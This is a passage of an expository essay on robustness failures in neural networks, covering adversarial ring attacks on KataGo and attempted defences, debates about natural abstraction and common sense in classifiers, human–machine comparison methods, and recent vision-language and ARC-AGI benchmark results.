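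The network may still have seen large rings in training. KataGo's public training run has collected more than 106 million games since 2020, so even if only 0.01% of them contained a large ring, that would be about 10,000 examples. But cases this rare contribute very little to the average loss, much less than the cows on sand did in the earlier example.

### Evidence for the counting theory

Wu's best evidence is that KataGo's error disappears when a misjudged position is changed so that the ring no longer closes, even if the group inside remains surrounded. It also makes no consistent difference whether most of the ring's liberties lie outside it or between the ring and the group inside. The blog post had expressed doubt about the theory because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supports the theory, since those problems contain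 no large ring.

The edited positions show that the closed ring matters, but other faulty rules would also fit them. A small ring around an empty point forms an eye, and eyes keep a group alive. A network that treated a large ring as something like an eye, for example, would also overrate closed rings and judge broken ones correctly. To tell the two rules apart, researchers would have to find the count inside the network or show that the error grows with the number of liberties and circuits, as the theory predicts.

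Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, so the ring was closed in one and open in the other. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but in layer 26 a few channels (the outputs of particular filters across the board) differed strongly. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels in much the same way as opening the ring did. So the network's treatment of rings seems to depend on a small part of its activity, but it's unclear from this whether those channels hold a count of liberties.

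Some later attacks also complicate the simplest version of the theory. *Beyond the Board* (2024), which reports experiments by the research institute FAR.AI, describes rings in which some stones don't touch. These stones form "bamboo joints", two facing pairs with a gap between them, which the opponent can't cut because either of two moves will connect them. A count that passed only between touching stones would stop at the gap. If the theory is right, the network must also pass counts across links that are certain to hold. This is plausible in a strong player, but it goes beyond Wu's description.

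Wu is more than 70% confident that the account is broadly right. That figure includes the possibility that the details are wrong but convolution and scarce data are still the main reasons.

### Three attempts at a defence

If scarce data are part of the cause, adding rings to the training games should help. KataGo's developers began doing this in December 2022. They started 0.08% of the self-play games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Within two months, Wu reported that the network judged many such positions much better. The original adversary won steadily fewer of its games, and won none of 50 against a network from May 2023 that used only 32 visits per move.

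Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested how well this and two other defences hold up when the attacker can train again. Their second defence was nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo until it resisted the latest adversary, playing 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself, and then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. For the third, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. The table includes one result from Wang and colleagues, for May 2023, and the undefended network for comparison.

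| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo without a defence, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Added positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
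| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the adversaries in the table win by capturing rings. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the amount of search differs and some adversaries trained for longer than others. Still, every defended program lost often to an adversary that had trained against it, and training the adversary usually took much less computation than the defence. The separately trained adversary, for instance, used less than 5% of the computation that went into the program it beat.

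The defences partly worked. After nine rounds, KataGo with a moderate amount of search beat almost all the adversaries it had trained against, and the separately trained adversary nearly always lost once KataGo had 4,096 visits. But KataGo still failed against new rings. The successive attacks differed in the size and place of the ring and in the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues report that people find these differences subtle and no harder to deal with, but each one was enough to defeat a network that had learned to handle the others. This looks more like learning a list of exceptions than learning to count each liberty once, which would have been enough to handle all the rings.

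The researchers also found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. One adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits by exploiting the rule against repeating an earlier position. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then can't legally recapture, even though one of the network's inputs marks the moves this rule forbids. More search protects KataGo better against this attack than against the ring attacks. These results suggest that the network misjudges other rare situations too, and that the ring is the most serious weakness found so far.

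In 2025, Shih and colleagues found similar errors in programs that solve Go problems by exhaustive search guided by a neural network. The network misjudged rare patterns, including a move that seems to lose several stones but lets the player capture in return. The search could eventually prove the right answer because these problems were confined to a small part of the board.

### Is convolution to blame?

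A transformer provides a direct test of one half of Wu's explanation, because each point can use information from any other point directly instead of relying on counts passed from neighbour to neighbour. If that restriction caused the failure, a transformer should avoid it. Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer entirely on its own games. With 32,768 visits per move, it reached about the level of the top human players and won two of three games against professionals. With twice as many visits, it lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had trained only against convolutional networks. It misjudged rings even on boards as small as 11×11, where distance can hardly be the problem.

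*Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, presents this as an answer to whether convolution is responsible, since the programs known to be vulnerable had all used convolutional networks. The result shows that a program can have the weakness without convolution, but convolution may still play a part in KataGo's case, since two designs can make similar errors for different reasons. The result also doesn't test the other half of Wu's explanation, the rarity of large rings in training, because they are presumably just as rare in a transformer's own games. This transformer also had far less training than KataGo, 563 GPU-days compared with more than 15,000, and so had fewer chances to learn from rare positions. Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better, and Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper one would.

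Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. A program that plays only itself always faces an opponent with the same blind spots. If neither side can tell that a ring is in danger, neither attacks it, so the ring usually survives and the result of the game seems to confirm that it was safe. Training against a varied population of opponents might correct this, and the researchers suggest several ways to do it.

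But another experiment suggests that self-play isn't necessary for the failure either. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two ten-block networks on a million games between strong human amateurs, with no self-play. One was purely convolutional, and the other, called ResTNet, had seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks, arranged so that the network detects local patterns before combining them across the board. In the test, described in an earlier version of the paper (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *ResTNet*), each network played 720 games against Wang and colleagues' original adversary, 30 from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring.

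| | Convolutional | Mixed (ResTNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary's success rate | 70.4% | 23.9% |
| Squared error in judging who will own the points | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Accuracy at recognising ladders | 59.2% | 80.0% |

The convolutional network had learned from human games and still lost most of the time, which suggests that self-play is not the whole explanation. It was much weaker than KataGo, though, so some of its losses may have ordinary causes. All the vulnerable networks were trained on games in which large rings were rare, whether people or programs had played those games.

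The attack succeeded less often against ResTNet, which suggests that architecture affects how serious the failure is. The third row concerns ladders, in which one player chases a group in a zigzag across the board. Beginners learn to read ladders early, yet ELF OpenGo often misjudged them. KataGo gets extra input that marks stones an opponent can capture this way. Recognising a ladder requires following a pattern across a long distance, and the transformer blocks evidently help with that.

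The second row gives the squared error in the networks' estimates of who will own each point at the end of the game, from −1 for White to +1 for Black. A completely wrong estimate has an error of 4, and an estimate of 0, or undecided, has an error of 1. So the convolutional network was often confident and wrong, while the mixed network did no better on average than if it had called every point undecided. Treating a ring as uncertain is still useful in play because it gives the program a reason to search further, but it falls short of recognising that the ring is in danger.

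ResTNet also faced an easier test than Tseng and colleagues' transformer, because its adversary had trained against KataGo and could not adapt to ResTNet. The version of KataGo trained with added ring positions also looked safe until someone trained a new adversary against it.

KataGo has since moved to transformers. According to its training site, version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, was the first official version to support them, and the project began switching its self-play to transformers in late August. By November, its strongest rated network was a transformer. The site describes the new models as stronger and more efficient than all earlier networks, but gives no results on rings. Their high rating doesn't show whether they judge rings correctly, because it comes from games against other KataGo networks, and the 2022 network was also the strongest of its time.

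### Did the programs learn what a liberty is?

The ring failure has become a test case for the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to learn the same concepts because the structure of the world makes those concepts useful. If the hypothesis is true, a network that performs well enough should learn roughly the concepts that people have.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* counts KataGo's failure as evidence against the hypothesis. Go has simple rules and few basic concepts. The author had been certain that AlphaGo and its successors would have robustly learned the most important ones, including liberties and living and dead groups. Instead, KataGo learned something very similar that worked in training but broke under attack. If the hypothesis fails for a concept this clear, after many millions of games, it would be risky to rely on it for less clear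 ones.

The post leaves open how serious this is. KataGo might almost have the right concepts, with one or two faults that extra training could remove, or it might have endlessly many faults. Tseng and colleagues' later results fall between these two cases. Nearly all the reliable attacks they found involve rings, which suggests a single underlying fault, but training on particular rings never removed it.

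Wu replied that two simple concepts fit ordinary games almost equally well. One is the number of different empty points next to a group. The other is a sum that starts with one stone's liberties and adds those of neighbouring stones, moving outward without turning back and correcting for empty points that touch the group on several sides. The first is more elegant mathematically, but the second is simpler to compute because it needs no record of the stones already visited. Programmers make the same mistake when they write code to explore a network and forget to mark where it has been, so that it works on trees but fails on loops. Since the two concepts differ only when stones form a ring, which is rare, a slight difference in how easy they are to learn can decide which one a neural network acquires.

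This is a good explanation of how the failure could arise, though Wu offers no direct confirmation. The strong form of the hypothesis still fails, because if a slightly wrong version of a concept is as easy to learn as the concept itself, the structure of the game doesn't lead every learner to the right one. A weaker form may still hold, in which learners converge on the right concept if their experience includes situations where the difference matters. Games against an opponent who attacks rings are such situations, and KataGo's judgement of rings did improve after its developers added them to the training games.

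Wu also tested three other independently trained programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, on positions with rings, and all of them made the same serious misjudgement as KataGo. This is some evidence that such networks converge on the same failure, but it is weak evidence about learners in general because the programs share a design and a training method. Human beginners, by contrast, are taught the rule that a liberty is an empty point, so they are not tempted to count one twice. Tseng and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a novice how to defend against the attack.

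## What does it mean to lack common sense about the problem?

People often explain failures like KataGo's by saying that the program lacks common sense about the problem. The phrase can refer to several defects, and a network may have one without the others.

### Definitions of common sense

In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed an "advice taker", a program that people could improve by telling it facts instead of rewriting its code. On McCarthy's definition, a program has common sense if it works out for itself a wide enough range of immediate consequences of what it already knows and what people tell it. For example, if someone tells it that a sofa has a new cover, it should conclude that the sofa is still a sofa. An ordinary image classifier doesn't come close to meeting this definition, because people can only tell it which label goes with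 which picture. In a 1984 note, *Definition of common sense for Kay Mills*, McCarthy separated common sense knowledge, such as what happens to an egg when you drop it, from the ability to use that knowledge.

Davis and Marcus (2015), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, survey attempts to give programs common sense, by which they mean the basic knowledge of space, physical objects and people that almost everyone has, and the reasoning that applies it. For example, someone who runs out of lettuce doesn't consider making the salad from a polyester shirt, and someone who hears that a pin was stuck in a carrot knows that the hole is in the carrot. Most of this reasoning is only plausible, meaning that its conclusions are reasonable but could be wrong.

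Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, define common sense as the ability to make effective use of ordinary knowledge, gained from experience, in pursuing ordinary practical goals. Their book *Machines like Us* (2022) develops the same definition. They complain that earlier projects collected millions of everyday facts but built "fact calculators", which draw conclusions in response to a user's question but don't use them to pursue goals of their own. In their view, people do most things by routine and use common sense when something unusual happens. Kautz's (2023) review of the book describes its example of a driver at a traffic light that has stayed red for five minutes. If the light is broken, the driver should turn round and cross at another junction. If it is the Fourth of July and a marching band is approaching, the street is probably closed for a parade,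 and the driver needs a route that doesn't cross it.

### Four complaints

A critic who says that a classifier lacks common sense may mean that it lacks any of these:

- background knowledge that rules out absurd answers
- the ability to notice that a case is strange
- a grasp of what the answer is for
- the ability to revise its rule after a single instructive failure

Davis and Marcus illustrate the complaint about purpose with a robot waiter that picks up a glass with a dead cockroach in it and pours the wine anyway. Its vision system may have labelled the glass, the wine and the cockroach perfectly, but the robot doesn't connect those labels to the reason for serving wine, which is that a guest wants to drink it.

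The complaint about revision goes back to McCarthy, who held that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it. The complaint is about what networks learn from examples, not only how slowly they learn. A few examples can have a large effect. Yang and colleagues' networks picked up a planted noise pattern from one to three training pictures, but they had learned only an association that happened to be in those pictures. A person who makes an instructive mistake usually learns why it was a mistake, and can then avoid others that look quite different.

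### The leopard-print sofa

The classifiers tested in a well-known blog post by Khurshudov (2015), *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*, seem to lack background knowledge. Khurshudov gave CaffeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a photograph of a sofa with a leopard-print cover, and it labelled the image a jaguar. Several commercial services also failed, although Khurshudov rotated the picture by 90 degrees for at least one of them. A person may never have seen such a sofa, but knows that big cats don't have armrests and that a sofa's cover can have any pattern.

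Khurshudov suggested that the network recognises leopards by detecting as many spots as it can. This would be an efficient rule, because a leopard's outline changes with every pose while its spots stay much the same. The spots also help separate leopards from jaguars and cheetahs, whose markings are different. One photograph can't show that the network ignored shape altogether, and later tests by Burgert and colleagues suggest that networks of this kind need local shape to classify ordinary photographs. But the mistake with the sofa shows that whatever the network had learned about sofas and cats wasn't enough to rule out an absurd answer.

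### An elephant in the living room

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in a picture and gives each box a label and a confidence score. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) tested how well detectors work when a scene contains an object that doesn't belong. They cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it at many positions in a photograph of a living room, and ran one of the best detectors of the time on the edited images.

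The detector had learned to find elephants, but it missed the elephant completely at several positions and labelled it a chair at another. Its results for other objects also changed, including some far from the elephant. It no longer detected a cup and some books, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

To measure how common such effects are, the researchers took 29 pictures, moved a pasted object across each one in steps of five pixels, and compared the detector's boxes with those for the original picture. They calculated the score

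S = (sum of overlaps between matching boxes) / max(boxes after − 1, boxes before)

Matching boxes have the same label, and their overlap is 1 if they coincide exactly. The −1 accounts for the pasted object's own box. If a room contains five objects and one disappears while the rest keep their boxes, S is 4/5, or 0.8. The table shows how often the score fell below two thresholds.

| Positions counted | S below 0.5 | S below 0.95 |
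|---|---|---|
| All positions | 20.6% | 53.7% |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any other object | 6.7% | 22.6% |
| Pasted object covers no other object | 4.5% | 9.0% |

Much of the disruption therefore came from the pasted object partly hiding others. When it hid nothing, about one position in eleven changed the results noticeably, and some of those changes may only have been shifted boxes. The living room is more striking than the typical case. But even with every original object in full view, the score fell below 0.5 in 4.5% of positions, which means that about half of the detector's description of the scene was lost.

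Rosenfeld and colleagues think these errors occur mainly because features from one object affect the decision about another. In one picture, a detector labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra, even when the researchers blacked out everything outside the cat's box. When they also blacked out the pixels around the cat inside the box, the label changed to "cat". When they then put random noise outside the box, it changed to "dog". They acknowledge that the unnaturally sharp edges left by pasting may cause some of the errors. Unfamiliar combinations such as elephants and books can't be the whole explanation, because similar errors appeared when the researchers copied an object from elsewhere in the same picture.

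People who see something unexpected do a double take. In Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room*, Tsotsos explains that human vision can go back and check the part of a scene that caused the confusion. The detectors passed information through their layers in only one direction. However, the experiment tested only indirectly whether they noticed anything odd, because none of them had an output for reporting it and the researchers didn't look for such a signal in the networks' internal activity.

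Making a detector ignore an object's surroundings wouldn't give it common sense either. Davis and Marcus discuss a kitchen photograph in which the cabinet knobs and some metal bowls would be hard to identify on their own. Viewers recognise them from the setting, and infer that there is a table under the tablecloth. People use context when an object is hard to make out, and can disregard it when the object is plainly an elephant.

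### More cases, or a model of the world?

Khurshudov's post gives two explanations for the misclassified leopard-print sofa, which have since become the main theories of what classifiers lack. The first is that such sofas are rare in the training data, and adding enough of them would solve the problem. The second is that there will always be another anomaly, so a good classifier has to represent the structure of objects.

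On the breadth theory, common sense is generalisation over a wide enough range of cases. People seem to have it because they have spent their lives seeing things in many settings, while a classifier may have been trained on only one narrow collection. The theory predicts that errors on strange cases will fall as training covers more kinds of case, even for kinds still missing from the data. For example, training on leopard-print chairs, curtains and cars should help with leopard-print sofas. It also predicts that a person with equally narrow experience would make similar mistakes.

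Davis and Marcus call this difficulty the long tail. A few kinds of case are very common, but a vast number are rare. Suppose 1% of pictures are strange, and there are a million equally common kinds of strangeness. A training set of 1.3 million pictures then contains about 13,000 strange ones, so it misses nearly 99% of the kinds. A set a hundred times as large still misses about 27%. More data helps a great deal, but a network that learned each kind separately would need an enormous amount. The breadth theory therefore depends on how much the network learns from one kind of strange picture about the others.

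The model theory holds that common sense requires a model of objects and causes, which predicting labels doesn't supply. *Machines like Us*, as Kautz describes it, sets out the minimum for such a model: the world contains things, things have properties, and events change those properties. A sofa's pattern, for example, is a property of its cover, and changing the cover doesn't change what the sofa is for, so a sofa in any print is still a sofa. The theory predicts that adding pictures will fix errors on the kinds of case added and on similar ones, but that a new kind of change will cause new errors. A system with the right model should handle the new kind the first time it sees it. It should also be able to answer questions about changes it has never seen, such as whether a shaved leopard would still be a leopard.

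Brachman and Levesque concede that decades of building models by hand have not produced a system that generally shows common sense. Kautz objects that any surprising event has unlimited possible explanations, and that their book's methods have no consistent way to choose the most likely one. For example, a driver at a stuck traffic light needs to judge that a fault is more likely than a parade on most days. Kautz argues that this requires probabilities, which a learner can estimate from data.

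Earlier results support parts of both theories. Among the networks Lonnqvist and colleagues tested, those trained on billions of pictures came closest to human accuracy on broken outlines, as the breadth theory predicts. Puebla and Bowers' networks improved after training on more styles of drawing but still failed on bent lines, and KataGo learned to handle particular rings but not rings in general. Both of these results fit the model theory better. Gupta and colleagues' experiment on sameness doesn't fit the simplest version of either theory, because the improvement came from a new training method and not from more kinds of drawing or a built-in representation of objects.

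The theories are also partly compatible, because a network might learn a model of objects if that were the best way to fit broad enough data. They disagree about whether this could ever be the best way to fit labelled data. To test this directly, researchers could train networks on objects with increasingly unusual patterns and materials but no changes of shape, then test them on objects that had been folded, inflated or cut in half. If accuracy on these altered objects rose steadily with the variety of the training pictures, that would favour the breadth theory, whereas improvement only on new patterns and materials would favour the model theory.

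### Competence and performance

Both theories assume that the failures reveal a missing ability. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, warns against assuming this too quickly. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is how it behaves when tested on that knowledge. For example, babies drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, though it can look as if they know nothing about gravity. They stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at a supported one, which suggests that they expect unsupported things to fall.

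One of Firestone's three proposals for making comparisons between people and machines fairer is to give the machine human limitations. Elsayed and colleagues required their adversarial changes to work on networks whose input passed through a simulated retina. To make such networks label a cat as a dog, the changes had to add features that looked doglike to people too, and people who saw the pictures briefly tended to answer "dog". In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues also report that subtle changes designed to mislead networks affect people.

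Another approach is to give people the machine's limitations. An ImageNet classifier can't label a meaningless pattern "wavy stripes", because it has to choose from its list. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, put people in the same position. They used 48 patterns that AlexNet had labelled as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Each of 200 people saw every pattern with two labels, AlexNet's and a random one from the same set, and guessed which was the machine's. They were right 74% of the time, where chance would be 50%, and they chose the machine's label more often than the random one for 45 of the 48 patterns.

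Crude colour matching might explain that result, since a bagel and an orange blob have similar colours. So Zhou and Firestone asked other people to choose between the network's first and second choices, which for one golden blob were "bagel" and "pretzel". People still favoured the first choice for 71% of the patterns. When people chose from all 48 labels, the network's label was among their five most popular answers for 63% of the patterns, compared with about 10% by chance. Results were similar when the researchers asked "What is this?" instead of asking people to think like a machine.

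Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed data from this work and ran five new experiments. They found much weaker agreement, which depended on the choice of pictures and the design of the test, and no agreement for pictures made by some well-known methods. The guessing experiments therefore show that some bizarre answers are reasonable choices from a bad list. That explanation doesn't apply to the sofa, because ImageNet's list includes a label for a couch.

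Finally, Firestone suggests fitting the task to each system. Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs until people could only just recognise the object. With slightly smaller crops, the share of people who recognised it fell by 0.71 on average, but the accuracy of computer vision programs fell by only 0.14. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features that the programs lack. When Funke and colleagues repeated the experiment with crops chosen to suit a network instead of people, the network's probability for the correct label fell by 0.99, so its recognition also dropped sharply, but at different crops from people's.

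Funke and colleagues recommend five checks for such studies:

1. Isolate the mechanism in question from other differences between the two systems.
2. Make the test conditions as equal as possible.
3. Don't assume that a mechanism is necessary because it is sufficient.
4. Test whether the finding holds for other tasks and pictures.
5. Watch for human bias in the design and the interpretation.

Their experiment with closed outlines illustrates the third and fifth checks. People seem to judge whether an outline is closed by following it all the way round, but a network that could use only patches of 33×33 pixels got nearly 90% right. In the training pictures, a loose end on a short line almost always meant that the outline was open, a cue nobody had intended to include. The checks can therefore count against a network as well as for it.

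Firestone gave sameness as an example of a difference between people and networks that survives fair testing. The pictures were simple, and people and networks chose from the same two labels. Firestone limited this conclusion to the networks tested, which was wise given Gupta and colleagues' later success. The distinction between competence and performance is a good reason to try a fairer test, but it doesn't show that a network has the ability. Kirichenko and colleagues found it in the bird classifiers by refitting the last layer. The attempts to fix KataGo have not revealed an equivalent ability with rings.

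### People miss gorillas

Comparisons can also be unfair when researchers assume that people don't make such errors. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, Buckner calls this bias "anthropofabulation", meaning that researchers measure other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes a human counterpart to the elephant experiment. Researchers asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for nodules in lung scans, and added a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule to the last scan. Twenty didn't report the gorilla, though eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

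Other studies found the same kind of blindness. When De Cassai and colleagues hid a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray, only 34 of 699 anaesthetists and trainees reported it, according to *Inattentional blindness in medicine*. People can miss something unexpected even when it is relevant to their task. In an experiment by Pammer and colleagues, summarised in *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*, people looked at road scenes for 1.5 seconds and judged whether it was safe to drive. One in ten didn't report a child running towards the road.

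So missing something strange doesn't prove that a system lacks the relevant knowledge, since every radiologist knows what a gorilla looks like. But the radiologists' failure differs from the detector's, because they were searching for something else, while the detector's whole task was to find every object. Presumably they would also have seen the gorilla at once if someone had pointed it out, and been more alert to oddities in the next scan.

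### Testing a skin-lesion classifier

The four complaints are easier to judge if we name an observation that would settle each one. Suppose a hospital has a classifier trained on 50,000 close-up photographs of skin lesions, which estimates the probability that a lesion is malignant and recommends whether to take a biopsy. In the training photographs, doctors often put a ruler beside the lesions that worried them. To make the test fair, the developers let the classifier answer "can't judge". They also show the photographs to dermatologists, without the patients' histories, to find out how often people fail.

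| Ability | Test | Present if | Absent if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | Photograph 200 lesions with and without a ruler, a plaster or a ring nearby | The probability hardly changes | The probability changes with objects that have no bearing on disease |
| Noticing strangeness | Mix ordinary lesions with coffee stains, painted moles and patches of dog skin | It answers "can't judge" for most of the odd pictures and few of the others | It answers "can't judge" equally often for both |
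| Grasp of purpose | Add that a surgeon will remove the lesion and send it to a laboratory anyway | It stops recommending a separate biopsy | It gives the same recommendation |
| Learning from one failure | Correct it once on a harmless mole that it called malignant because of a ruler | It makes fewer errors with other rulers, and with coins placed there for scale | Only its answer for that picture changes |

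A classifier could pass the first test by giving every lesion the same probability, so the developers also need to check that it responds to features that matter, such as an irregular border. They should include objects they didn't think of during training, because a network that has only learned to ignore rulers may still respond to plasters. The odd pictures should also include kinds they didn't think of during training. If the developers set the classifier to answer "can't judge" for 5% of ordinary lesions, one that can't recognize odd pictures will give that answer for about 5% of the coffee stains too.

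The test of purpose requires the system to do more than pick the more likely label. Suppose missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If p is the probability of cancer, a biopsy is worthwhile when 50p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above about 2%. A lesion with a 10% chance of being malignant is probably benign but still needs a biopsy. The developers can build in the 2% threshold, but then they, rather than the system, have taken the purpose into account. A classifier that accepts only photographs cannot take the planned operation into account, so we know without running the test that it will fail.

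The correction can be a single labelled picture or, if the system accepts language, a sentence. Developers would have to retrain an ordinary classifier on the corrected picture, and they should check its answers on unrelated lesions before and after retraining. If the classifier makes fewer mistakes on pictures with rulers only because it now calls more lesions benign, it has not learned what was wrong with its first answer.

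## Do larger models trained on images and language do better?

Most of the classifiers in the older experiments learned from a single collection of labelled pictures. A vision-language model joins a vision encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers, to a language model, so it can answer questions about the picture. It learns from much more data, including text with facts that labels leave out, such as that sofas come in any pattern. If classifiers lack common sense because their training is narrow, these models should have more of it. Results on them can go out of date within months, so it matters which model was tested and when.

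### Left, right and a second view

In *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) tested 18 models on photographs that differ only in how the objects are arranged, such as a dog under a table and the same dog on top of it. All of them did poorly. One model got only 56% right, although it had come close to human accuracy on a standard set of questions about pictures.

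Two years later, small open models were still erratic. *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition* (Khemlani, Tran and colleagues, April 2025) tested three of them on pictures of two objects side by side on a table. Llama 3.2 was right 98% of the time when asked whether one object was to the left or the right of the other. When asked to pick a false statement from four, two of which were false, it was right 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

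Neither result still holds for the strongest models. Deng, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Space?*, ran newer models on the 2023 photographs. GPT-5 averaged 98.1%, compared with an estimated 98.8% for people. BLIP-2, an older model, averaged 46.8%.

The same paper describes a harder test that GPT-5 mostly fails. The model sees two photographs of one scene and has to choose between two descriptions of how the camera moved. GPT-5 scored 0.66, where guessing would score 0.50. People scored 0.91, although that figure comes from only 40 examples, and a specialised program that matches points between the two pictures scored up to 0.99. Swapping the photographs reverses the right answer, but GPT-5 reversed its answer only 59.7% of the time. It became nearly perfect on simpler camera movements when the researchers told it how an object had shifted and explained that the camera must have moved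 the other way. However, with that information it could work out the answer from the text alone.

Other tests from 2026 found similar results. *SpatiaLab* (2026) reports that models reliably recognise simple relations between two things but fail when they must combine several cues. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), GPT-5.4 got 42.9% of questions about spatial relationships right, compared with 88.6% for people, but both scored 83.3% on navigation. Hoehing, Rushe and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* that models that write out their reasoning before answering do better.

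Part of the weakness may come from misreading the picture. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) describes a test in which three models copied out 15×15 grids of filled and empty cells. The models did far better when the picture showed the cells as text characters than when it showed them as black and white squares. On the squares, they got only 60–73% of the cells right, while leaving every cell empty would have scored between 58% and 89%, depending on the grid. The paper suggests that the models depend on something like text recognition for this kind of precision.

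### Shape from many views

The clearest gain is in three-dimensional shape, and it came from a change in the training task, not from language. VGGT is a transformer trained to take several photographs of a scene and predict where each camera was and how far away each point is. Bonnen and colleagues tested it on sets of three pictures, in which two show the same object from different angles and the model must pick out the third, which shows a different object. Some objects were chairs and tables, and others were invented shapes with no name.

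Nobody had trained VGGT to do this, so the researchers used its confidence. For each pixel the network outputs a depth and a confidence s, and the main part of its loss is

s·e − α·log s

where e is the error in the depth and α is a constant. For a given error, this is lowest when s = α/e, so if the expected error halves, the best confidence doubles. The network should be more confident about two photographs of the same object, because it can match points between them. The researchers ran it on each pair of pictures and took the one with the least confident pairings as its answer.

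With accuracy rescaled so that guessing gives 0% and a perfect score is 100%, VGGT scored 83.0% and people scored 78.9%, a difference that could be chance. DINOv2, which learned from single pictures and serves as VGGT's encoder, scored 28.5%. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to DINOv2, which has no confidence output and had to be scored by comparing its internal activity for the three pictures instead. The cases that were hard for VGGT were also hard for people. Human accuracy rose from 63.0% on the sets where VGGT was least confident to 92.5% on those where it was most confident.

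VGGT has no built-in representation of objects, so its results are evidence against the view that a network can't learn a model of the world from data. But predicting depth and camera position rewards a model of the scene much more directly than predicting a label does, so the results support training on broader data only if the task is also suitable. They also concern only shape, since VGGT has not learned what an object such as a chair is for.

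### Puzzles with an unstated rule

Another kind of test measures whether a system can work out a rule it has never seen. In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that François Chollet began in 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers how the first grid in each pair turns into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2*, by Chollet and colleagues, reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version in May 2025. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

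The third version, described in ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small interactive games on a 64×64 grid with 16 colours. At each turn the player presses one of a few keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell, and then sees what has changed. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. For example, a key might move a block, and the level might end when the block's pattern matches another on the grid. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, only basic notions such as objects, holes, inside and outside, gravity, and things that pursue goals. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people need, so a system can't do well by trying everything.

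People can solve all of these games, but the best models scored under 1% in March 2026. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

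This is strong evidence that the models can learn how an unfamiliar situation works from a few well-chosen trials, which the older classifiers could not do. It is weaker evidence about which concepts the models use. The 30-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores shows that the setup matters as well as the model. Systematic search can also replace some of the understanding. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes an untrained program that keeps track of the states it has visited. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in a preview of the benchmark, though that count, unlike the official score, doesn't penalise wasted moves.

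Training on similar puzzles is another possible explanation. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this inflated scores on the first two versions. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, which are the benchmark's colour codes, although the prompt had not mentioned them. The third version uses private games to make such training harder.

Asking people or models for the rule behind a right answer can show which concept they used. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked for these rules on 480 simple puzzles from ConceptARC, each centred on a concept such as "inside" or "same". When given the grids as numbers and allowed to run code, o3 solved 76% of the puzzles, while people solved 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that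 was wrong or that fitted the examples without using the intended concept. The same was true of about 7% of people's correct answers, though the rules for nearly a fifth of their correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify.

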